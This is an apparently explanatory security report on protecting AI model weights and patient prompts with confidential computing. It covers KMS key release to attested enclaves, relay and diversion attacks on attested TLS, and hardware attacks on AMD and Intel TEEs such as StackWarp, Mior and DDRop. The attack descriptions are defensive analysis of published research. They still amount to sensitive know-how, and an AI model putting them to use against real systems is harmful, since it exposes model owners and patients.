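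Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in cryptographic protocols, and confirmed that it met their security goals. In their formal model, they assume that the hardware works as promised and treat the confidential virtual machine and the GPU as one trusted unit. Their threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks, including interposers and swapped GPUs. Like other attestation evidence, the hashes do not measure the model's quality.

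### Saving ciphertext to decrypt later

An attacker who cannot decrypt the model today can store it until they can, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". The owner should assume this has already happened, because the host in the threat model has the encrypted file from the beginning. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several things that could later allow the attacker to decrypt it, including a compromise of the KMS, advances in codebreaking and quantum computers.

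Quantum computers threaten the most common public-key encryption methods far more than they threaten AES. AES uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. The best known general quantum attack on it, Grover's algorithm, would reduce the search for a 256-bit key from about 2<sup>256</sup> steps to about 2<sup>128</sup>, which is still far too many to carry out. Public-key methods let anyone encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. For the most common ones, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to calculate the private key from the published one.

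| What the attacker has saved | Protected by | With a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| The encrypted weights | AES-256 | Still secure |
| The data key, wrapped by a secret key in the KMS | AES-256 | Still secure |
| The data key, wrapped with a public key | RSA or elliptic curves | Exposed |
| A recording of the KMS sending the data key to an enclave | TLS and the enclave's public key | Exposed if both use RSA or elliptic curves |

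Even if an owner encrypts the weights with AES-256, an attacker who recovers the data key can decrypt them. In Red Hat's design, the owner releases a private key to the enclave to decrypt the model, which implies that the data key is wrapped with public-key encryption. If that wrapping uses RSA or elliptic curves, anyone who saves the published image will be able to decrypt the model once a suitable quantum computer exists.

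Wrapping the data key with AES in the KMS avoids this problem in storage, but the key still has to travel to the enclave through the host, which can record the traffic. A recording of a single enclave startup would be enough to recover the data key and, with the saved file, the whole model.

The remedy is a post-quantum method such as ML-KEM, a public-key standard NIST published in 2024 to resist quantum computers. Using it in the TLS connection protects everything sent over that connection, including the data key. The owner should make the change before the first enclave starts, since a later upgrade won't protect traffic the host has already recorded. If the host already has recordings, the owner can encrypt the next version of the model with a new data key and deliver that key over the upgraded connection.

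How much this matters depends on how long the information must stay secret. A commercial model may be obsolete in a few years, although one with dangerous capabilities could remain dangerous for much longer. The hospital sends its prompts under similar public-key encryption, and a patient's record can stay sensitive for a lifetime, so the hospital may have more reason than the model owner to insist on post-quantum encryption.

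When the owner retires a model, it can guard against a future compromise of the KMS by deleting the wrapping key and every copy of the data key. A thief who later breaks into the KMS will then find no key that can decrypt the saved file.

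## Releasing the key to an attested enclave

Before the KMS releases the data key, it must verify that the request comes from the approved program. It must also encrypt the reply so that the host, which relays every message, cannot read it.

### The exchange, message by message

In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave connects to the KMS over TLS and presents evidence that contains a short-lived public key. The KMS returns the data key encrypted to that public key. Their steps do not include a challenge from the KMS, but it is easy to add one. The full exchange then goes as follows:

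1. The enclave generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. It opens a TLS connection to the KMS, checks the KMS's certificate and asks for a particular model's data key.
3. The KMS sends a nonce, *N*, here a random number that it uses for this request only.
4. The enclave calculates H(*N* ‖ *P*), where *P* is its public key and H is a hash function, and passes the result to the hardware.
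5. The hardware signs the measurement, the firmware version, the debug status and that hash.
6. The enclave sends the signed evidence, *P* and the wrapped data key to the KMS.
7. The KMS checks the evidence, unwraps the data key, encrypts it to *P* and sends it back.
8. The enclave decrypts the data key with its private key and starts decrypting the weights.

The fourth step uses the report data field, 64 bytes that the program in the enclave can fill with any values. The hardware signs these bytes without interpreting them, so the signature shows only that the measured program supplied the hash. The KMS can trust *P* because people have reviewed that program and know that it submits only keys it generated.

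### What each check prevents

| What the KMS checks | What an attacker could do if it didn't |
|---|---|
| The signature and the chip maker's certificates | Write false evidence in ordinary software and get the data key without a TEE |
| The measurement | Run a program that leaks the weights inside a genuine TEE |
| The firmware version | Run the approved program on firmware with a published flaw, then read its memory |
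| The debug status | Start the approved program in debug mode and read its memory |
| The nonce | Present old evidence again |
| The hash of the public key | Send genuine evidence with the attacker's own public key |
| Which data key this enclave may have | Use an enclave approved for a minor model to get the key to a valuable one |

Most of these omissions give the attacker the weights immediately, but a missing nonce does not. If the host replays evidence from March, the KMS encrypts its reply to the public key from March, and the host cannot read it. But an attacker who later obtains the old enclave's private key could present the March evidence in October and, if the KMS still accepts the measurement, receive the data key to a model that did not exist in March. With a nonce, the attacker would need an approved enclave to answer the challenge in October.

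Several real verifiers have left out checks like these. In its audit of WhatsApp's AI service, Trail of Bits found that the attestation had no guarantee of freshness and that nothing compared the reported firmware version with the chip's certificate. The second omission matters because an attacker who has taken over old firmware might make it report a newer version number. The certificate for its signing key would still give the old one. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026), the AMD processor derives that key from a secret in the chip and the versions of its firmware, so old firmware signs with a different key from new firmware.

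Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) list two more examples in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, could accept evidence from AMD processors with empty or missing report data. Such evidence is not tied to any public key, so an attacker could combine it with their own key. Edgeless Systems' Contrast, which runs Kubernetes programs in confidential virtual machines, generated policies that did not detect every substituted program image. The developers rated both flaws critical.

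A verifier can also perform every check correctly and still fail to distinguish two programs. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in c8s, the version of Kubernetes that does not trust its control plane. A node's launch measurement omits the containers that start later, so two pods on one node have the same measurement, and either could request the other's secrets.

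Confidential AI gives each workload its own identity, based on the code it runs, and makes the key depend on that identity. A pod that runs a different image, or the right image with different start-up arguments, gets the encrypted weights but no key. The arguments matter because they can change what an approved program does. This protection relies on the measured software on the node to identify each workload correctly, so the model owner has to review that software too.

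### Conditions in an AWS policy

Amazon's KMS itself verifies the signature on a Nitro enclave's evidence and lets the key's owner set further conditions in the key policy. The evidence contains several numbered measurements called PCRs, and the policy can require a specific value for each.

| Policy condition | What has to match |
|---|---|
| `kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0` | The hash of the enclave image |
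| `kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR3` | The hash of the access role assigned to the parent instance |
| `kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR4` | The hash of the parent instance's identifier |
| `kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR8` | The hash of the certificate that signed the image |

In the running example, the model owner could allow decryption only if PCR0 matches the approved enclave version and PCR3 matches the role used by production servers. A condition on PCR8 alone would be more convenient because a new release signed with the same certificate would pass without a policy change, but every retired release signed with it would also pass. A condition on PCR4 would restrict the key to one parent instance, which is awkward for a service that often replaces its servers.

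These conditions apply only to the policy statement that contains them, so another statement could still let an administrator decrypt without evidence.

### Joining the evidence from the CPU and the GPU

The exchange so far covers only the program on the CPU, which will pass the weights to GPUs. If the KMS checked CPU and GPU evidence separately, a host could combine genuine evidence from a confidential virtual machine with genuine evidence from a GPU in another server. The GPU attached to the virtual machine might then not be in confidential mode.

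Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, prevent this by putting one piece of evidence inside the other. The authors work at Manifold Labs and Intel, and their platform, Targon, rents out machines whose owners remain anonymous. About every 72 minutes, each machine has to prove its state again:

1. A validator, one of the participants that check machines, sends a nonce.
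2. Nvidia's attestation software, running in the confidential virtual machine, produces a signed report that all the attached GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode.
3. The virtual machine combines this report with details of the machine and puts them in the user-data field of its TDX evidence. The processor signs the result, which also covers the nonce.
4. The validator forwards the evidence to a key broker, which has Intel's attestation service verify the TDX part.
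5. The broker compares the TDX measurements with the expected ones and validates the Nvidia report.

The machine can receive work only if every check succeeds. TDX report data holds only 64 bytes, so a design like this would normally put a hash there and send the full GPU report alongside. In either case, a host that swaps in a report from another GPU invalidates the processor's signature.

Nesting proves that the attested virtual machine handled this GPU report, but not that the report came from a GPU attached to that machine. To ensure that it did, the software in the virtual machine must obtain the report over an authenticated connection to the GPU rather than accept a file from the host. The KMS can rely on the software to do this only because the TDX measurement identifies the software.

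In the boot process Patidar and colleagues describe, the broker releases the key to the virtual machine's disk on TDX evidence alone, and the GPU report comes in only with the later checks. If the model weights were on that disk, the virtual machine could decrypt them before anyone outside had checked the GPUs. The model owner could avoid this by using the boot key only for the operating system and withholding the model's data key until the joint TDX and GPU evidence has passed.

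Targon also tries to stop a provider from moving a virtual machine to different hardware. The broker records the IP address from which the virtual machine first attested and rejects later requests from any other address. If the address changes for a legitimate reason, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible. The measure is weak against a determined provider, because the provider controls the local network and could route another machine's traffic through the same address.

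Meta makes the confidential virtual machine check the GPU itself. At boot, the virtual machine compares the GPU's signed report with Nvidia's reference values and shuts down if they differ. The checking code also lists the firmware versions that Meta uses in its data centres, and the virtual machine accepts no others. A user's phone then needs to verify only the CPU evidence, because an approved virtual machine would not be running if the GPU had failed the check. However, the host supplies Nvidia's reference values, so the code must also verify that they came from Nvidia. With nested evidence, the KMS can repeat the GPU check and catch a mistake in the virtual machine's code. Repeating the check seems worth the extra work when a single key release exposes a whole model.

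### How a relay attack works

The hospital also has to connect to an attested enclave before it sends patient records. In a TLS connection, the client and server first exchange fresh random public values, called key shares, from which both calculate the same secret. The server then sends its certificate and signs the exchange with its private key. These steps are called the handshake, and application data, such as a prompt, normally follows them.

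Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to this process. In intra-handshake attestation, the server sends the evidence during the handshake, together with its certificate. The enclave has to put something in the report data that ties the evidence to this particular connection. Suppose it uses only a nonce chosen by the hospital's software. A malicious host can then mount a relay attack, passing off genuine evidence from one machine as if it came from another:

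1. The hospital's software tries to connect to the enclave, but the host answers instead and receives the nonce.
2. The host opens its own connection to the real enclave and sends the same nonce.
3. The enclave returns valid evidence containing it.
4. The host forwards the evidence to the hospital, where every check succeeds.
5. The hospital sends a patient's record, encrypted with keys that it shares with the host.

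The host can carry out this attack without stealing a key or breaking the TEE. Putting the server's public key in the evidence stops this version of the attack, because the host cannot sign the handshake without the matching private key. If the host obtains that private key, the attack works again.

### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

Sardar and colleagues tested seven choices of report data with ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks, and found all seven insecure. In the model, encryption is unbreakable, so the attacks ProVerif finds come from the order and content of the messages.

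| Value tied to the evidence | Where developers have used it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | An earlier version of Meta's service |
| A separate nonce for attestation | |
| The early exporter, a value calculated from the client's first message | |
| The server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, and Meta's updated specification |
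| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | A draft internet standard |

A secure protocol must ensure that if the client accepts evidence *e* on a connection with key *x*, and the enclave issued *e* on a connection with key *y*, then *x* = *y*. A relay attack uses two connections, one from the hospital to the host and one from the host to the enclave, so the keys differ.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, distinguish three levels of this condition, depending on which key *x* and *y* stand for:

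- **Level 1:** the shared secret calculated from the key shares.
- **Level 2:** the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake.
- **Level 3:** the key that encrypts the client's application data.

Each level implies the ones before it. The hospital needs level 3 because the application key protects its patient records. In March, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reported that none of the mechanisms the team had tested by then reached even level 1. The list of tested mechanisms differed from the table by one entry. The team proposed a repair within the handshake that reaches level 2.

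Level 3 probably can't be achieved during the handshake, because the application key depends on everything up to the server's last handshake message, which comes after the evidence. To include a value based on that key, the evidence would have to contain the result of a calculation that uses the evidence itself.

### How a private key could leak

The systems that include the server's public key in the evidence, such as Cocos AI and Contrast, are exposed to this attack only if the enclave's private TLS key leaks or an attacker can predict it. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US vulnerability database's entry for the Cocos AI flaw, lists physical access to the server, side channels and transient execution attacks as possible causes of a leak. Transient execution attacks exploit work the processor does in advance and then discards. Sardar and colleagues add two causes that don't involve attacking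 the hardware. A bug in the enclave program could reveal the key, or an operator could generate it elsewhere and load it into the enclave, leaving a copy outside.

An attacker may also be able to guess the key if the enclave generated it from poor random numbers. For instance, two virtual machines started from the same snapshot could produce the same key. Sardar and colleagues point to CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make some forms of the random-number instruction return values that were not random enough while reporting success. Nobody has shown that this flaw compromised an attested TLS system. If it did, the evidence would still look valid, because the hardware signs the report data without checking how the enclave made the key.

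As long as the private key has not leaked, attestation lets the hospital check what software is running, which a normal certificate cannot do. Sardar argues that attested TLS adds little security, and gives a false sense of it, because it fails when the key leaks, just as ordinary TLS does. That criticism is too harsh because it overlooks this check. An attacker who can read a key from enclave memory can often read prompts there too, so they gain less from relaying attestation. They gain much more when the key leaks through a copied virtual machine, a faulty random-number generator or an operator's backup, because they can then impersonate an enclave whose memory they cannot read.

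### CVE-2026-33697 and the vendors' replies

CVE-2026-33697, a flaw with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors. Version 0.7.0 introduced a redesigned attested TLS, but according to NVD the new design had the same weakness. There was no patch when the entry appeared in March 2026. Users could only reduce the risk by keeping firmware current, checking every field of the evidence and, where possible, having both sides attest and present certificates from a trusted authority.

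| System | What its developers did |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the attack publicly in February 2026; published an advisory in March and two more, both critical, in August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium project | Archived the vulnerable code in July |
| Contrast | Published an advisory on relay attacks in July |
| Privasys, which makes enclave software | Published five advisories on 3 September and moved two libraries to attestation after the handshake the next day |
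| Meta's service for WhatsApp | Changed its specification to include the server's public key |

This table follows the timeline by Sardar and colleagues, except for the last row, which comes from comparing their July and September lists. In September they still considered Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable. Privasys's move to post-handshake attestation did not end its vulnerability disclosures. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) records a critical flaw, disclosed in October, in older versions of Privasys's enclave operating system. The flaw belongs to one of the two weakness categories that NVD assigns to Cocos AI.

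Meta's change improves security because a relay attack now requires a stolen key, which it did not when the evidence contained only the client's nonce. In Meta's October white paper, the user's phone still opens an attested TLS session with the enclave. The session passes through an outside company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Meta, and then through Meta's network. The best place for a relay attack is therefore inside Meta, whose staff the system is supposed to exclude. An insider would at least find it hard to target a particular user.

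Trail of Bits did not find the relay attack in its audit of Meta's service. Sardar attributes this to the audit's lack of formal methods, meaning mathematical analysis of the protocol. This is plausible because Trail of Bits found many implementation errors that a formal model in ProVerif would have omitted. A model owner commissioning a review should ask for both an implementation audit and a formal analysis of the protocol.

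Sardar and colleagues also compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for several attacks on TEE hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because attacks score lower if they require physical access, even though a hostile service provider has that access from the start.

### Diversion to another genuine enclave

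In a relay attack, the hospital's connection ends at a machine that only pretends to be an enclave. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to a different machine that really runs the approved program and supplies its own evidence. The two are easy to confuse; SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), for example, uses both terms for the same finding.

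| | Relay | Diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Where the connection ends | At the attacker | In a genuine enclave on the wrong machine |
| Whose evidence the client sees | Another machine's | That machine's own |
| What the attacker can read | Everything the client sends | Nothing, unless they can break into that machine |
| Main defence | Tie the evidence to the connection | Tie the evidence to known machines |

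*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine open to physical attack. The attacker may own such a machine. A hospital that expects its records to go to a guarded data centre could be sending them to a server in someone's garage, even though the attestation has a correct measurement and a valid signature.

Trail of Bits found that the evidence in WhatsApp's service was not tied to Meta's own machines. Contrast had a similar flaw and accepted correct evidence from any machine, as described in OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026). An attacker who could intercept Contrast's traffic and extract secrets from any one TEE machine could therefore impersonate the service. This is a realistic concern, because De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged TDX evidence by interfering with a server's memory (*DDRop*,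 2026).

The remedy is a list of permitted machines. *TEE Anchor* proposes evidence that a machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation, while other designs check each chip's identifier. Sardar and colleagues ask how a client would learn which identifiers are legitimate. Apple's public ledger of the Google hardware in its Private Cloud Compute service is one possible answer, but a small provider that often replaces its servers might struggle to maintain such a ledger.

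*TEE Anchor* also counts its proof of ownership as a defence against relay attacks, on the grounds that nobody can physically attack a trustworthy organisation's machines. It describes protocols that put the server's certificate in the evidence as robust, whereas Sardar and colleagues proved that tying evidence to the server's public key was insecure. They disagree because they make different assumptions about how the private key could leak. A secure building would be enough if only a physical attack could reveal the key, but it does not help against a bug, a cloned virtual machine or poor random numbers.

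### Moving attestation after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues urge developers to attest after completing the TLS handshake. Both ends can then calculate an exporter, a value that depends on the secrets of that connection. The enclave includes the exporter in its evidence, and the client compares it with its own. If the hospital's connection to the host produces 58 and the host's connection to the enclave produces 91, the hospital sees the mismatch and sends nothing. The host can't make the values match, even with the enclave's leaked TLS key, because each value depends on fresh random contributions from both ends of its connection.

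Attesting later creates a new risk that an application could send data as soon as the TLS connection opens, before the attestation result arrives. Paul Wouters asked how to prevent this at a November 2025 meeting whose minutes appear in the IETF's *SEAT*. The IETF develops internet standards, and SEAT is its working group on attestation over secure connections. The hospital could use a software library that holds back every prompt until the check succeeds, but a formal model of the protocol would not show whether a particular program does this.

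The competing drafts have developed as follows:

- In March 2026, Usama and Tiru (2026) asked SEAT to adopt a post-handshake design that ties the evidence to a fully authenticated server.
- In July, the authors of an older intra-handshake draft withdrew it after the relay findings. A successor remained under discussion, with an added post-handshake stage for repeating the attestation.
- Also in July, IETF's *Intra-vs-post* (2026) set out the trade-offs and group members' opinions, in the hope of reaching agreement.
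- Ritz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture*, proposed an overall architecture as individuals, not on behalf of the group.
- In August, Reddy and Tschofenig (2026), in *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation*, specified how applications could exchange the post-handshake messages without any change to TLS.

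All of these are drafts that can still change, so a developer who needs attested TLS today has to choose without a finished standard. Sardar and colleagues argue that a separate mechanism inside the handshake is unnecessary because long-running services have to repeat attestation anyway. This argument applies well to a model server that runs for weeks. However, Sardar is also an author of the post-handshake design, and the evidence for its security is less complete than the evidence against the alternatives. His September draft says only that attestation after the handshake "may prevent relay attacks".

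Other researchers have proposed different repairs. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which ties the evidence to the server's fresh key share, *Y*:

*b* = H(server label, type of key exchange, *Y*)

The enclave includes *b* in its evidence, and the client calculates the same value from the *Y* it received. A relay that forwards the enclave's *Y* cannot calculate the connection's secret, and if it substitutes its own *Y*, *b* no longer matches. Stealing the server's long-lived signing key doesn't help the attacker. But the enclave must never attest to a key share the attacker supplies, so TLSLatch has the measured kernel confirm that *Y* came from an active connection on the same machine. Sardar and colleagues argue that only a value based on a shared secret can prevent relays. TLSLatch instead uses public values and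 relies on the kernel, and it was not among the seven mechanisms they tested.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) checks whether two programs are on the same machine. The component that handles the evidence encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key that only TEEs on its own machine can derive. The TEE that received the original request then tries to decrypt it. If an attacker has sent the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

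### What a relay could gain from the KMS

The proofs by Sardar and colleagues cover connections in which the server attests and the client checks, as when the hospital connects to the enclave. In key release, the enclave is normally the client and the KMS is the server, and the proofs make no claims about that case. Their reasoning still helps to show what an attacker could gain from a relay.

Suppose the host opens its own TLS connection to the KMS and presents fresh evidence from a genuine enclave. The KMS accepts the evidence and encrypts the data key to the public key in the evidence. The host receives the reply but can't decrypt it, because the private key is still in the enclave. If the KMS relied on TLS alone and sent the data key without this extra encryption, the host could read the data key.

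| How the KMS sends the data key | Relay without the private key | Relay with the private key |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted to the attested public key | Gets only ciphertext | Gets the data key |
| Through a channel tied to a nonce only | Gets the data key | Gets the data key |
| Through a channel tied to the enclave's public key | Gets nothing | Gets the data key |
| Through a channel attested after the handshake | Gets nothing | Gets nothing, if the design works as intended |

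In the first row, the private key is the one the enclave made for this request. In the other rows, it is the enclave's TLS key. The reference design belongs in the first row, so the relay findings do not by themselves expose its weights. But the TLS connection in that design adds less protection than it seems to, because it lets the enclave verify the KMS, while the KMS identifies the enclave only by its evidence. An attacker with both fresh evidence and the private key could open their own TLS connection and decrypt the reply.

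A model owner can reduce this risk by having the enclave make a new key pair each time it requests the data key, use more than one source of random numbers, and erase the private key after receiving the data key. Operators should never start production enclaves from a snapshot taken after a key was made. The owner could also attest the channel after the handshake and still encrypt the data key to the enclave's one-time public key, so that a thief would have to defeat both protections. The extra effort is small because an enclave requests the data key only when it starts.

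The hospital can protect its prompts in the same way, by encrypting each one to a public key in the enclave's evidence, as OpenPcc does. If it relies on attested TLS alone, every record it sends during a relayed session is exposed.

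## Flaws in the hardware on which everything rests

A hardware flaw can expose secrets to an attacker even when the KMS and the hospital's software carry out every check correctly. If the processor's isolation fails, the attacker can read or change what the enclave is processing. If its attestation mechanism fails, a program that leaks the weights can pass for the approved one.

A flaw in an AMD or Intel processor can expose a model even when the GPU running it has no flaws, because in Nvidia's design the weights pass through the confidential virtual machine in plaintext.

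### Software attacks on AMD processors

In 2026 researchers disclosed six attacks that let a hostile host break AMD's SEV-SNP without opening the machine. Two of them also require control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, but a service provider already has that control.

| Attack and month of disclosure | What the attacker must control | What fails | Gain | Fixes from AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
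| StackWarp, January | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Correct execution of programs | Alter, and then read | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked, April | Hypervisor and BIOS | Set-up of memory protection | Read, alter, forge evidence | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST, May | Hypervisor | Protection of the chip's internal settings | Read, alter, forge evidence | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
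| Staleus, June | Hypervisor | Agreement between caches and memory | Read, alter | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
| Mior, November | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Set-up of memory protection | Read, alter, forge evidence | SEV firmware in August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall, November | Hypervisor | Clearing of cached data | Read | Microcode in August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

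AMD sends most of these fixes to server makers, so server owners receive them after the dates in the table. The dates for Mior and Skyfall come from The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

The StackWarp attack exploits hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found that a host running on one half of a core could shift the stack pointer of a confidential virtual machine on the other half. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps temporary values and the address to return to after each subroutine. A shift of the right size can make the program skip a check or use the wrong value. In tests, the researchers bypassed a password login, ran their own code in the virtual machine's kernel and recovered an RSA private key from a single faulty signature.

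In an inference service, control of the kernel would expose the weights and the prompts. A stolen TLS key would also enable a relay attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD released microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, to fix StackWarp months before its disclosure. Zhang and colleagues advise turning hyperthreading off on machines without the fix. The model owner can enforce this remotely, because AMD's evidence includes a launch setting for hyperthreading, as Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde explain in *BREAKFAST*.

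### Misdirecting the security processor

AMD's chips contain a small separate processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), which sets up protection for confidential virtual machines and signs their evidence. At start-up, it fills in a table recording the owner of each memory page. Everything it writes to memory crosses the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip.

XCA, the website of the ETH Zurich team behind four of the attacks, traces them to a mismatch in this design. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS and hypervisor as hostile, yet both can reconfigure the network on which the PSP depends. The attacks exploit this in different ways:

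- **Fabricked** diverts the PSP's writes while it sets up the ownership table. The set-up appears to succeed, but the table does not keep the hypervisor out.
- **BreakFAST** diverts the PSP's writes into the chip's configuration settings, which the hypervisor has no permission to change itself. The attacker can then turn off the protection that stops other devices from reading a virtual machine's memory.
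- **Staleus** makes the PSP ignore the processor's caches, so the PSP and the main cores work with different versions of the same data.
- **Mior** diverts the PSP's reads as well as its writes to a device the attacker controls. The values look right when the PSP checks them, although part of the real table is still empty.

All four attacks let the host turn on debug mode in a virtual machine that forbids it, and then read and change its memory. They are also reliable. Giersfeld and colleagues report that BreakFAST always worked and took 1 to 25 milliseconds. Mior's debug test succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News.

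Forged evidence is the greater danger to a model owner. In a second Mior test, the team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, and the PSP then signed evidence describing the harmless machine. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde also forged evidence in *FABRICKED*. *RMPocalypse*, published in October 2025, had already done so with an attack on the same ownership table.

The repeated attacks on one table suggest that fixing each flaw separately will not be enough. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts the fabric's routing "yet again". The attack is unrelated to the Fabricked fix and works on firmware from before and after it. The team demonstrated it on one Zen 5 processor, the latest AMD generation in these tests, and considers the two previous generations potentially affected.

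AMD describes two of these flaws as milder than the researchers do. It scores Fabricked at 5.9 out of 10 and Staleus at 4.0, counting only a loss of integrity in both cases. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that Staleus depends on precise timing, whereas XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports a 100% success rate and full access to the virtual machine's memory. AMD's notice cites the researchers' report under a different title, so AMD may have assessed an earlier version of the attack. A model owner should go by what the researchers demonstrated, because a host that can turn on debug mode can copy the weights. A provider that installs patches in order of severity score might patch these two flaws late.

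The long list of AMD flaws does not show that Intel's processors are safer. Schlüter and colleagues also considered Intel, but found the analysis infeasible because Intel's mechanism for checking the interconnect is proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD because it offered documentation and open-source code.

### Leaks from caches and memory accesses

Skyfall only reads data. When the host deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor loads part of the machine's saved state into a cache before the failure and leaves it there. The host can then recover it by measuring small differences in timing. *SKYFALL* attributes the leak partly to gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of flaws, the Transient Scheduler Attacks of 2025.

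The Skyfall team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They had modified the machine to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, which made the test easier than a real attack. They say a hostile host could instead step through an unmodified machine until the key appeared. In an inference service, the obvious target would be the 32-byte data key, which the processor must handle while decrypting the weights.

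TDXRay applies to Intel TDX and reveals memory access patterns but not contents. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) describes it as a set of tools that lets a host trace a virtual machine's memory use down to a single cache line, typically 64 bytes. AMD considers such side channels known and outside its own threat model, and advises programmers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

This advice is easier to follow for weights than for prompts. A conventional model reads all its weights whatever the prompt, so the pattern of memory reads reveals little about their values. But a tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in a table, and the entries it reads depend on what the patient's record says. Engineers can make the tokenizer read the same entries for every prompt, but that makes it slower.

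### What memory encryption leaves out

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt data before sending it to the memory chips. This encryption lacks randomness and a check that the data is current, two protections that a careful owner gives the encrypted model file.

Without randomness, the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose the enclave stores a patient's test result, positive or negative, at one address, and an observer sees this sequence:

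| Patient | Ciphertext at the address |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7A |
| 2 | 7A |
| 3 | C4 |
| 4 | 7A |

If the observer knows that patient 1 tested negative, they can infer without breaking the cipher that patients 2 and 4 did too and that patient 3 tested positive. The same kind of repetition can reveal a cryptographic key if the program using it reads or writes different values depending on the key's bits.

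The check for current data is called freshness, and without it the memory is open to rollback attacks. If the enclave replaces "access allowed" with "access denied" but the new value never reaches the memory chip, the processor keeps reading "access allowed".

Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but it covered at most 512 MB. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel weakened the encryption on servers to support up to 1 TB. Stronger protection that added an 8-byte version number and an 8-byte tag to every 64-byte block would need another 250 GB for 1 TB of data. The processor would also have to protect the version numbers from rollback, adding work to each memory access.

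Chip makers have partly compensated by restricting software's access to the ciphertext. According to Wilke's dissertation, SGX and TDX stop software from reading or writing it, while SEV-SNP originally stopped only writing. AMD has since added an option called ciphertext hiding, which also blocks reading. These restrictions apply inside the processor, so they do not stop someone who can tap the connection between the processor and its memory.

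### Four attacks with an interposer

An interposer plugs in between the processor and a memory module. Four attacks in 2025 and 2026 used one to exploit the missing protections.

| Attack | Memory type | What the interposer does | Missing protection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, October 2025 | DDR4 | Records traffic | Randomness | Forge Intel SGX evidence |
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses | Freshness | Read and alter SGX enclaves; forge AMD evidence |
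| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Records traffic | Randomness | Forge SGX and TDX evidence; extract keys from AMD virtual machines |
| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | Drops writes | Freshness | Read, alter and forge evidence on TDX; interfere with AMD virtual machines |

The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks show that DDR5, the newer type of memory, is less safe than it once seemed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that DDR5's redesigned commands do block the address trick behind Battering RAM.

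#### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues built equipment for recording memory traffic from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They used it to extract the key that certifies an Intel machine's evidence from a server whose security status was "UpToDate", the best result a verifier can receive. They could then sign evidence for any SGX or TDX program without running it in a TEE.

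The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work outside any TEE. They presented genuine evidence from a GPU in another computer and used forged TDX evidence to make that GPU appear to belong to their machine. A verifier relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to link the GPU to the CPU, so if the CPU evidence is forged, genuine GPU evidence does not show that the GPU work is protected.

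Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding turned on. They attacked OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running code designed to take the same time whatever the key. Such code helps against the access tracing in TDXRay, but it did not prevent this attack because the encrypted values themselves revealed the key.

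#### DDRop

DDRop's interposer costs $159 in parts, excluding research and assembly. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that an attacker can install it in minutes and that it works at the memory's full speed, whereas the TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down. After one visit to the machine, the attacker can carry out the rest of the attack in software.

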